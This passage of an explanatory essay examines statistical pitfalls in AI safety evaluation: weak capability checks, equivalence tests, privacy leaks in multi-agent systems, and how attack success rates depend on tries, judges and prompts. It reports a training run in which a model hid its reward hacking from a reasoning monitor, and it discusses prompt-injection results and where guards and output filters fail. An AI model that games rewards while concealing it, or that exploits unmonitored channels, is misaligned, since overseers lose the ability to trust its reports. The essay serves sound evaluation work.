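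"No significant drop" therefore means only that the test didn't rule out chance, and a small test rarely can. Chen and colleagues show how much damage such a test can miss. They had AI agents invent training methods to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in small open-weight models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method also had to pass a capability check on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's.

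MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten final methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. But instruction following got worse for all ten, and IFEval scores fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. All ten still passed the capability check because, as Chen and colleagues explain, it allows any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. They say the check rules out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

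The rule about intervals is part of the reason. At 70% accuracy on 200 questions, each interval extends 6.4 points in either direction, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 12.7 points apart. That is stricter than necessary, because chance rarely pushes two scores to opposite ends of their ranges at once. An ordinary test of the difference between the scores would detect a fall of 9 points at that accuracy, and the smallest fall it could detect is under 10 points at any accuracy. It would therefore have detected at least the largest of these losses.

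A consistent direction across many small tests can also reveal a loss that none of them establishes alone. If the methods had no effect on instruction following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The true probability is higher because the runs aren't fully independent. They used the same prompts, and some used the same original model.

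A weak check matters more when someone is searching for methods that pass it. The agents scored roughly 150 methods for a typical problem and kept the one with the best safety score. If some methods improve safety by worsening instruction following, the search will tend to favor them unless the loss is large enough to fail the check.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin, the largest acceptable change, and then calculates a confidence interval for the actual change. The researcher can claim that two systems are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If only losses matter, the researcher can use a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the worst plausible loss in the interval be within the margin.

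Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 79% and the equivalence margin is 3 points. With 200 questions per condition, the 90% interval for the change runs from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 5.6. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the test doesn't show equivalence either. With 20,000 questions per condition, the interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a loss of 0.3. The loss is now statistically significant, but small enough that the two systems are equivalent within the margin.

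An operator who checks only accuracy can miss a large rise in harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that pass each piece of text through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Operators can speed up such a model by using fewer experts. With about a third of the selected experts removed, accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than 1.8 points. But under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, harmful compliance on Qwen1.5-MoE rose by 18.4 points, well above the paper's 3-point margin.

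SafeStart restores all the experts while the model reads the request and writes the first eight tokens of its response. To test whether this was enough, the researchers compared each model with its original version on 889 new requests, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. Harmful compliance was still 0.6 points higher than in the original on Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.8 points higher on OLMoE and 2.6 points higher on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The first two models passed the non-inferiority test, which had a margin of 3 points, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed because the interval around its estimate extended past that margin.

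The choice of margin needs its own justification. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they set theirs after running the first two models. When they reran the original models with the prompts in a different order, harmful compliance changed by as much as 2.75 points, so a much smaller margin would have been hard to use. But on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing experts had added only 5.8 points, so a 3-point margin would allow about half of that increase.

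The same method works for capability, with a margin for lost accuracy, and it would have changed the outcome of a check like the one Chen and colleagues used. If two models each scored exactly 80% on 200 questions, the 90% interval for the difference would be plus or minus 6.6 points, so the test couldn't rule out a 3-point loss. When there is no real loss, showing with 80% power that any loss is under 3 points takes about 2,200 questions per condition if results aren't paired by question. A 1-point margin takes nine times as many.

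### Studies that report little or no loss

Some safety training may reduce capability very little. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which *Safety Tax* had not tested. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. Their method has the model draft, criticize and revise a response, then rewards the result according to 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Attack success rates fell by up to 68.7% compared with the starting model, while accuracy stayed level or improved on GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

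Each of these benchmarks has more than 1,000 questions in its standard test set, so a fall of about 5 points from 80% would probably have been visible if the researchers used the full sets. Qwen2.5-7B lost 9.5 points on one of them, GSM8K, after its preference training, so the result here is good evidence against a loss of that size. One plausible reason for the absence of such a loss is that the reward included helpfulness and honesty, whereas the DirectRefusal examples taught a model only to refuse.

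A loss of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed, and none of the three tests covers long free writing, follow-up questions or detailed instructions, where other studies found damage. If the fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals also reduced its ability, QA-LIGN could match the resulting baseline and still be less capable than Meta's original model.

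## Averages that hide an unprotected channel or group

Averaging can hide a loss in one subject across benchmarks or a channel that no safeguard covers. An AI agent that handles medical records might leave a patient's diagnosis out of its final answer but include it in a message to another agent, an input to a tool or a log file. Suppose a tester checks four such channels in 100 runs. The table shows three ways to combine the results.

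| What leaked | Mean of the channels | Worst channel | Runs with any leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel in 40 runs, the others never | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Each channel in 10 runs, never two in the same run | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| All four channels in the same 10 runs | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The mean is the chance that a randomly chosen channel leaks in a randomly chosen run. Multiplying it by the number of channels gives the average number of leaking channels per run, which is 0.4 in all three cases. Engineers can use the worst channel's rate to decide what to fix first and to judge how much an intruder could learn by reading that channel alone. The any-channel rate is the chance that at least one channel leaks in a run, which is probably what the patient wants to know.

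Of the three measures, only the mean can fall just because the tester counts more channels. Adding four channels that never carry data would lower the mean from 10% to 5% and leave the other two unchanged.

Like the combined false-refusal rate of several guards, the any-channel rate depends on overlap, but the individual rates limit it:

highest channel rate ≤ any-channel rate ≤ sum of the channel rates

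The lower limit applies if the leaks overlap as much as possible, and the upper limit if they never do.

### Leaks between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks inside systems of cooperating agents. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the system 29 sensitive facts, but the task requires 3. A leak occurs when any of the others appears in a channel, even in paraphrase. Each of five models attempted every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegates work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

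| Runs with a leak | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | no such channel | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | no such channel | 46.7% |
| Mean of the measured channels | 43.2% | 47.6% |
| Any measured channel | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work raised the mean leak rate across the three channels by 4 points and the share of runs that leaked in at least one channel by 26 points, but a developer who checked only the final output would conclude that it reduced leaks by 37%. With two agents, that any-channel rate is almost the same as the rate for messages, because nearly every run that leaked elsewhere also leaked in a message. If the three channels had leaked independently, 88% of runs would have leaked somewhere.

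The drop in output leaks may have another cause. El Yagoubi and colleagues point out that the coordinator receives a more structured task than the single agent, which could make its answers less wordy. They didn't test a single agent on a task structured the same way.

The rise in the any-channel rate may also be overstated, because it compares one channel for a single agent with three for several agents. Messages and shared memory exist only when there are several agents, so that exposure is new. But a single agent can also leak through tool inputs and logs, which the comparison leaves out. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. If single agents do this as often, their true any-channel rate is well above 43.2%, and the gap could be much smaller.

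An any-channel rate covers only the measured channels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the five models in the main test, at 28.1%. In the smaller test, its tool inputs leaked in 74% of scenarios and its logs in 85%.

Checking more channels also produces more false alarms. In a validation test, the detection system wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless text segments. If it checked one segment in each of three channels and its errors were independent, it would flag 13.7% of clean runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their language-model judge misses 7.4% of real leaks, but false alarms inflate the rates. When an expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks, 94 were real.

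### The share of leaks that an output check misses

In 2,076 of the 4,979 two-agent runs, the final output was clean but an internal channel leaked. That is 41.7% of runs, and El Yagoubi and colleagues summarize it by writing that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations. The denominator is wrong for that claim, since it includes the 31.1% of runs that didn't leak at all. Of the runs that leaked, an output check would miss

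41.7 / 68.9 = 61%

Here the slip makes the researchers' own finding look weaker. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) repeats it, giving 41.7% as the share of violations missed.

The choice of denominator also changes the comparison between models. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Output leaked | Only internal channels leaked | Leaking runs that an output check misses |
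|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 34.2% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the fewest hidden leaks as a share of all runs. But an output check would miss a larger share of its leaking runs than of any other model's, because the model rarely leaked in its final answer. An operator should use the total number of leaking runs to choose a model, and the last column to decide whether an output check is enough.

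### A filter on one channel

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested defenses on a smaller set of attacker-free scenarios chosen to involve more disclosure. The first two columns of figures are their results. The mean weights the two rates equally, and the last column uses the limits above.

| Defense | Final output | Internal channels | Mean | Runs with any leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% | 39.5% | 48–79% |
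| Output filter | 1% | 31% | 16% | 31–32% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% | 18% | 30–36% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% | 18.5% | 29–37% |
| Privacy prompt | 19% | 29% | 24% | 29–48% |
| Role separation | 22% | 28% | 25% | 28–50% |

The output filter lowers the mean from 39.5% to 16%, which looks like a 59% cut in leaks. Yet at least 31% of runs still leak, because the filter never sees the internal channels. (A guard that reads only text has the same weakness with images.)

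The actual drop in the share of leaking runs depends on how often both kinds of leak occurred in the same run. If every internal leak occurred in a run whose output also leaked, the share fell from 48% to 31% or 32%, a cut of about a third. The 59% figure would be right only if no run leaked both ways. That seems unlikely, since nearly all output leaks in the main test occurred alongside an internal leak.

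Ranking by the mean also puts the output filter first among the five defenses, although the filter did not protect the internal channels. The defenses' worst-channel results range only from 28% to 31%, too close to rank them on a small set of scenarios.

A defense can reduce leaks in internal channels if it operates there. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype to remove unneeded sensitive facts from messages and shared memory, and tested it on 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while output leaks stayed at about 8%. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the prototype removed some information that the agents needed.

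### Whether internal sharing is harmful

A message between two agents in the same system may not harm anyone. If both agents run on one company's servers and only that company can read their messages, a diagnosis passed between them hasn't reached an outsider. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that using private data internally is not by itself a privacy breach. They measure how much of the data an attacker can recover from what the system exposes.

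El Yagoubi and colleagues accept the distinction. They separate sharing more than a task requires, the added risk from doing so, and an actual breach, and they say their benchmark mainly measures the first. They defend measuring it by citing the principle of data minimization, under which an organization should use and share only the personal data it needs, even internally. European, American and Quebec privacy rules all contain some version of this principle. Extra copies of data can also end up in a log that outsiders read, or within reach of an agent that an attacker has compromised.

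The 68.9% is therefore best read as how often the system broke a strict sharing rule, not as an estimate of how many patients' records reach a stranger. The output figure is a closer estimate of that for a company that trusts all its agents and secures its logs. The internal figures matter more if one of the agents belongs to an outside supplier.

*Loose Lips* (2026), a paper on privacy in conversations between agents, instead criticizes AgentLeak for measuring whether someone can extract data and not whether cooperating agents disclose it by accident. This is only partly right, because half of AgentLeak's scenarios have no attacker. Messages leaked data in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones.

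Ogundoyin and Ikram address harm more directly by recording who receives each fact. They ran 485 scenarios with agents arranged in different ways, and specified which agents could have which facts. Overall leakage stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to agents added by the larger arrangements rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%. The 0% is true by definition, since the smallest arrangement has no added agents. Even so, an operator who saw only the overall rate would not have known that adding agents was sending private data to new recipients.

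Knowing the recipient also lets a defense preserve more of the permitted disclosures. Redacting every sensitive fact that a detector found reduced disclosure from 96.7% to 28.3%, but only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures survived. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that redacts a fact only if the recipient isn't allowed to have it. Disclosure fell almost as far, to 29.25%, and 94.1% of the permitted disclosures survived. The leakage rate alone would make the two defenses look equivalent.

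All five models in AgentLeak date from 2024, so current models may leak at very different rates. Ogundoyin and Ikram's results are from October 2026, but their scenarios and definitions differ from AgentLeak's, so comparing the two studies can't show whether models have improved.

Even an any-channel rate can miss a leak spread over several messages if the judge reads each message separately. One agent might mention a patient's birth date and another the name of a specialist clinic, and someone who read both could work out who has which illness. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that individually safe outputs can reveal sensitive facts when combined.

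### Behavior that moves out of sight

The output filter left internal leaks unchanged. A safety intervention can also cause displacement, in which unwanted behavior moves from a measured channel to an unmeasured one or continues without being mentioned.

Google found a case in its own training data and described it in October 2026, when it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa. During a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in question are reward hacks, which earn a good score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from the model's safety report:

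| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words about reward hacking in the reasoning | 61% lower |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | 26% more common |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was probably cheating more. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26% increase in suspicious features means that it took 126 at the end, silent shortcuts rose from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to about 80. The word count could fall much further than that because the model may also have discussed each shortcut more briefly.

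In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of reward hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Testers can distinguish displacement from a channel that was unprotected all along by measuring the other channel before and after the intervention. Internal leaks were at 31% both with and without the output filter, so the filter had not displaced leaks into that channel, whereas in Google's run the silent share more than tripled. Where the other channel is hard to observe, testers can examine the result of the behavior, as Google did when it checked the solutions as well as the reasoning.

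### Costs that differ by language

An average over users can hide one group's results, just as an average over channels can hide one channel's. Kashif and colleagues found this in their bias audit for refusals about different nationalities. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied whether safety training makes answers less helpful in some languages than in others.

Yoon and colleagues compared four open-weight models with altered copies that rarely refuse. Making such a copy involves finding a pattern in the model's activations that is associated with refusal and editing the parameters to remove it. They translated 300 harmless requests that look risky, drawn from XSTest, OR-Bench and a harder part of OR-Bench, from English into five other languages. GPT-5 mini judged which version of each model gave the more helpful answer.

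Safety Cost measures how often the judge preferred the altered copy. If a model is poor at Thai, both versions are poor at it, so comparing them largely removes the effect of its weak Thai. The table gives results for three models and four languages, from a subset with 450 comparisons per language.

| Language | Safety Cost | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.6% | |
| Chinese | 35.8% | +4.2 points |
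| Thai | 41.2% | +9.6 points |
| Korean | 44.3% | +12.7 points |
| Average | 38.2% | +6.6 points |

If 90% of a service's requests were in English and 10% in Korean, the average would be 32.9%. That is only 1.3 points above the English figure, so the operator would have little reason to suspect a problem in Korean.

The name "Safety Cost" can mislead, because two equally helpful versions would each win half the time. All the figures in the table are below 50%, so the judge preferred the safety-trained version overall in every language. Its advantage was smaller in Korean and Thai, but the results don't show that safety training made the average answer worse. Some of the advantage may come from damage done by removing the refusals, but this probably doesn't explain the differences between languages, since the gap between the two versions on ordinary tasks was similar in each language.

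If each comparison counts as an independent win or loss, the Korean and Thai differences are too large to attribute to chance, but the Chinese difference is not. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order, with a difference of 10.5 points for Korean. The results also changed little when Yoon and colleagues translated the answers back into English before judging.

Refusal rates would not have shown much of this. On the harder part of OR-Bench, differences in Safety Cost closely followed differences in refusals. On XSTest and the rest of OR-Bench, safety training changed refusal rates much less, usually hardly at all, but Safety Cost still differed between languages. When both versions answered, the judge's reasons for preferring one mostly concerned how usable and complete its information was. A safety-trained model can answer a Korean user's question politely but leave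 out the practical steps, and a test that only counts refusals would count that answer as a success.

A low Safety Cost can also be a sign of weak protection. For Qwen3-32B, the fourth model, it was 57.4% in English and averaged 47.9% in four other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower figure to safety training that barely took effect outside English, which leaves users of those languages with more harmful answers. With the other models, many languages had both less protection than English and a higher Safety Cost. A report that breaks down Safety Cost by language therefore needs to break down the safety benefit too.

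Yoon and colleagues confirmed the Qwen3 pattern without altering a finished model. They trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same multilingual data, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples. Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the other four languages they could test. This result supports the method, but it supports the main finding less strongly because Safety Cost was highest in English.

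### Simpson's paradox

An average can also move in the opposite direction from every group it covers. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it can happen when the mix of cases changes between two measurements. Suppose the operator in the example trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and accuracy falls on both short and long requests. Over the next month, most customers who send long requests switch to another service.

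| Requests | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 810 of 900 (90%) | 801 of 900 (89%) |
| Long | 50 of 100 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 860 of 1,000 (86.0%) | 809 of 920 (87.9%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 1.9 points even though the model has become worse at every type of request. The original model would have scored 89.1% on the new mix of requests, so losing difficult requests raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the training lowered it by 1.2.

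The operator can avoid the paradox by using a paired comparison or by calculating both averages with the same mix. Accuracy falls from 86.0% to 84.1% with the original mix and from 89.1% to 87.9% with the new one. The size of the loss depends on the mix, but any fixed mix shows a loss when every group gets worse. If some groups improve and others don't, the choice of mix can determine whether the average rises or falls, so the operator should choose it before seeing the results.

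A breakdown by group can also rule out a change of mix as the explanation for a difference between two averages. In a separate test of four software frameworks without attackers, El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in 28% to 35% of message tests, compared with 68.8% in their main runs. They attribute the difference to the attacks in the main runs. But the leak rate in the main runs without attackers was 69.3%, so removing the attacks would not have lowered the overall rate. The two tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in their scenarios or in how the agents were set up.

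## Attack success rates that count different things

An attack success rate is a share of attack goals, so it depends on how many tries the attacker gets at each goal. Some evaluators collect one response per goal. Others collect hundreds and count the goal as met if the judge finds any of them harmful. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

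1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Researchers call both figures attack success rates, but they are estimates of different quantities.

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two attack methods on Llama 2 13B and reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own and 0.31 for an established one. They collected one response to each request for the established method. For their own, they collected 392, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined this comparison and found that judging only the selected response gives a slightly lower rate than judging all 392, so the comparison was effectively between the best of 392 tries and a single try. If all requests were equally difficult, a method that succeeds on only 0.56% of tries could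 score 0.89 on the best-of-392 measure.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, single responses succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. That is lower than the established method's 31%, but the figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show which method is better. A fairer test would give each method 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. Chu and colleagues (2024) had given each of 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request and compared them with a baseline of unaltered requests sent once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline had a success rate of 0.31 and the best method 0.88, while most of the others scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses vary widely, they got 0.83. They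 used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage of the elaborate methods could have come from the extra tries.

### Defenses against a persistent attacker

The number of tries matters just as much when researchers test a defense. Suppose every attack goal has a 10% chance of success per try without a defense. Defense A lowers this to 1% for every goal. Defense B completely blocks nine goals in ten and leaves the tenth at 10%.

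| Tries per goal | No defense | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 392 | 100% | 98% | 10% |

Both defenses appear to stop 90% of attacks when the attacker gets one try. When the attacker gets 392 tries, defense A stops almost nothing, while defense B still blocks the attacker on 90% of goals. If a developer reports only the one-try rate, readers can't tell which kind of defense they are getting.

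Real systems fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had a 4.7% chance per try, the formula would give 38% for ten tries and 99% for 100. The measured rates are probably lower because goals differ in difficulty. Attacks achieve the easy ones within the first few tries, and further tries at the hard ones add little. If the tries at each goal are independent, applying the formula to an average one-try rate therefore gives an upper limit. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed that limit, so evaluators need to measure the many-try rate directly.

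The success rate of the "best" attack can refer either to the single attack that works on the most goals or to the best attack for each goal. Suppose a tester has ten attacks, each of which works on a different tenth of the goals. The best single attack succeeds on 10% of goals, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on every goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both measures. Some researchers also choose the best attack and report its success rate using the same goals, which tends to make the attack look stronger than it would on new ones.

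### A system card with several attempt counts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, reports the success of prompt injection attacks on AI agents by number of tries. Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from its public competitions across 37 scenarios.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
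| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

In 2026, VentureBeat compared documents from four developers, covering models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated prompt injection attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

Rates at the same number of tries can still differ because the test has changed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 tries, using an earlier version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. In September, the rate was 4.8% on a version with new attacks and scenarios, and with guards that could pass a request to an older model. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% on the September test was almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same test, but a reader who compared it with Opus 5's July figure would conclude that it was only half lower.

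A mismatched comparison can still support a conclusion when the mismatch works against the side that comes out ahead. Anthropic notes in its July document that one try against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more than the 2.0% for 15 tries against Opus 5. Extra tries can only help the attacker, so comparing both models at one try would favor Opus 5 even more. In the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31, the mismatch instead favored the method that came out ahead.

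Anthropic's September document also shows how the unit of counting changes the apparent benefit of a guard. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without a guard that inspects incoming material for hidden instructions. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the results for Opus 5 when it reasons before acting.

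| Attacker and measure | Without the guard | With the guard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, successful tries | 2.68% | 0.39% | 85% |
| Earlier attacker, scenarios breached at least once | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 59% |
| Stronger attacker, successful tries | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Stronger attacker, scenarios breached at least once | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0% |

Against the stronger attacker, the guard cut the number of successful tries by four fifths but did not fully protect any scenario. If every try had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 5.5 tries on average with the guard and 1.1 without it.

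How much those extra tries matter depends on what happens after a failure. If the operator detects and cuts off the attacker with probability d after each failed try, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With d at 50%, the guard would lower this chance from 95% to 31%. If failures have no consequences, the guard only delays the attacker. Anthropic describes its test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target system in advance and risk detection with every try. The rate per try is more useful to an operator who watches for failed attacks, and the rate per scenario is more useful to one who doesn't.

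The second measure is imprecise when there are few scenarios. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 tries, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios. The apparent benefit of the safeguards may therefore rest on three scenarios.

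### Zero successes and rare failures

Without the guard, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its tries against Fable 5.1. A separate cybersecurity guard had sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through that model. Fable 5.1 answered the 2,826 requests that the cybersecurity guard let through, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 56.87% is therefore the success rate against the service a customer would use in that configuration, rather than against Fable 5.1 alone.

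Even if a test records zero successes, a persistent attacker could still succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticizes Chouldechova and colleagues for offering only a qualitative diagnosis, which doesn't measure how much evidence is missing or identify where more data would help. This is somewhat unfair to their work on repeated tries and judge error, which includes formulas and measurements, but they say little about rare events.

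When no attack succeeds in n tries, the 3/n rule gives an approximate upper limit on the true success rate at 95% confidence. With no successes in 2,826 tries, the true rate could still be about 0.11% per try. At that rate, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The real upper limit is probably higher because many of the tries used the same scenarios and so aren't independent. More tries at these scenarios would reduce the uncertainty about them but would reveal little about attacks on different tasks.

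### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Defenses that developers tested only on fixed sets of attacks have repeatedly done worse against attackers who adapt to them. Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker. Against Opus 5, the success rate per try on the same 40 scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan replaced an earlier attacker with a stronger one. Gray Swan had trained both attackers on these scenarios, so neither rate estimates how often a random attacker would succeed on an unfamiliar system.

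A fixed set of attacks can also give a new defense an unfair advantage. Anthropic notes that models which served as targets in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants often tailored their attacks to them, so it leaves those models out of its comparisons. The same bias could arise if a developer collected attacks against an undefended model and then reused them to test a defended version. The defended version would look safer partly because nobody had tried to attack it.

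A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking whether an update has weakened a system against known attacks, since the tester can run the same cases on both versions. But a low attack success rate on that set is weak evidence that the system would withstand a determined attacker, who can try attacks outside it.

### Judge error

Two researchers who agree on the number of tries and the attacks can still get misleading results from an inaccurate judge. Let α be the true attack success rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. With one response per goal, the expected result is

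measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the expected measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, so the first looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

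An evaluator who knows t and f can recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Both systems then come out at 0.50. The evaluator has to estimate t and f separately for each system, usually by having people check a sample of responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely assess their judges this way, and recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack method.

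Judge error can make a defense look either worse or better than it is. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A defense that cuts the true rate from 20% to 2% would lower the measured rate only from 26% to 11.6%, so a 90% reduction would look like 55%. Now suppose a different defense leaves the true rate at 20% but changes the style of responses, so that the judge catches only 60% of the harmful ones. The measured rate would fall from 26% to 20%, an apparent reduction of 23%.

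Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), whose judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%. If both judges were supposed to measure the same thing, at least one was badly wrong about at least one model.

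Repeated tries make false alarms more serious. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, a system that never produces anything harmful will appear to fail on 39.5% of goals after 50 tries. False alarms could account for some of the 0.83 success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained by plain repetition, especially because they used a setting that makes responses unusually varied.

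### Test prompts that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues identify another weakness of the 0.83 in the underlying prompts. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first try without any attack, and the rate reached 80% to 94% in some categories. But many of the requests were harmless, including one for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work and another for tips on using adult dating apps, so the high rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe.

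Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering one would clearly have violated the policy, while seven requests were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether a model could do a task, such as writing campaign materials, but didn't give enough detail to do it. In the sample responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. A model that refused only that request would still have a 90% attack success rate in this category.

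Chu and colleagues concluded that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. The rate may accurately measure how often the models answered requests, but it isn't good evidence of policy violations.

Including harmless prompts in a test can also make a worse defense score better, if refusing them counts as preventing an attack. Suppose a test has 60 harmful prompts and 40 harmless ones, and an undefended model answers 12 of the harmful prompts and all the harmless ones. Its measured attack success rate is 52%. A defense that stops half of the harmful answers lowers the rate to 46%. A defense that stops none of them but refuses 20 of the harmless prompts lowers it to 32%.

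Differences in attack success rate between categories may also reflect the choice of prompts. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the test's adult-content prompts were milder. The comparison is more meaningful if both sets are random samples of the harmful requests users send, because the difference then describes ordinary use.

### When a comparison is valid

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing for the claim in question. Comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-try rate usually fails this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate accurately measure its intended quantity. Unequal judge errors and harmless prompts violate it even if both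 systems get the same number of tries.

Testing two systems with an identical procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new model on the test prompts, the test measures different things for the old and new models. The procedures also don't always have to be identical. A fair comparison of a system's behavior in English and French needs different prompts in each language but the same definition of harm.

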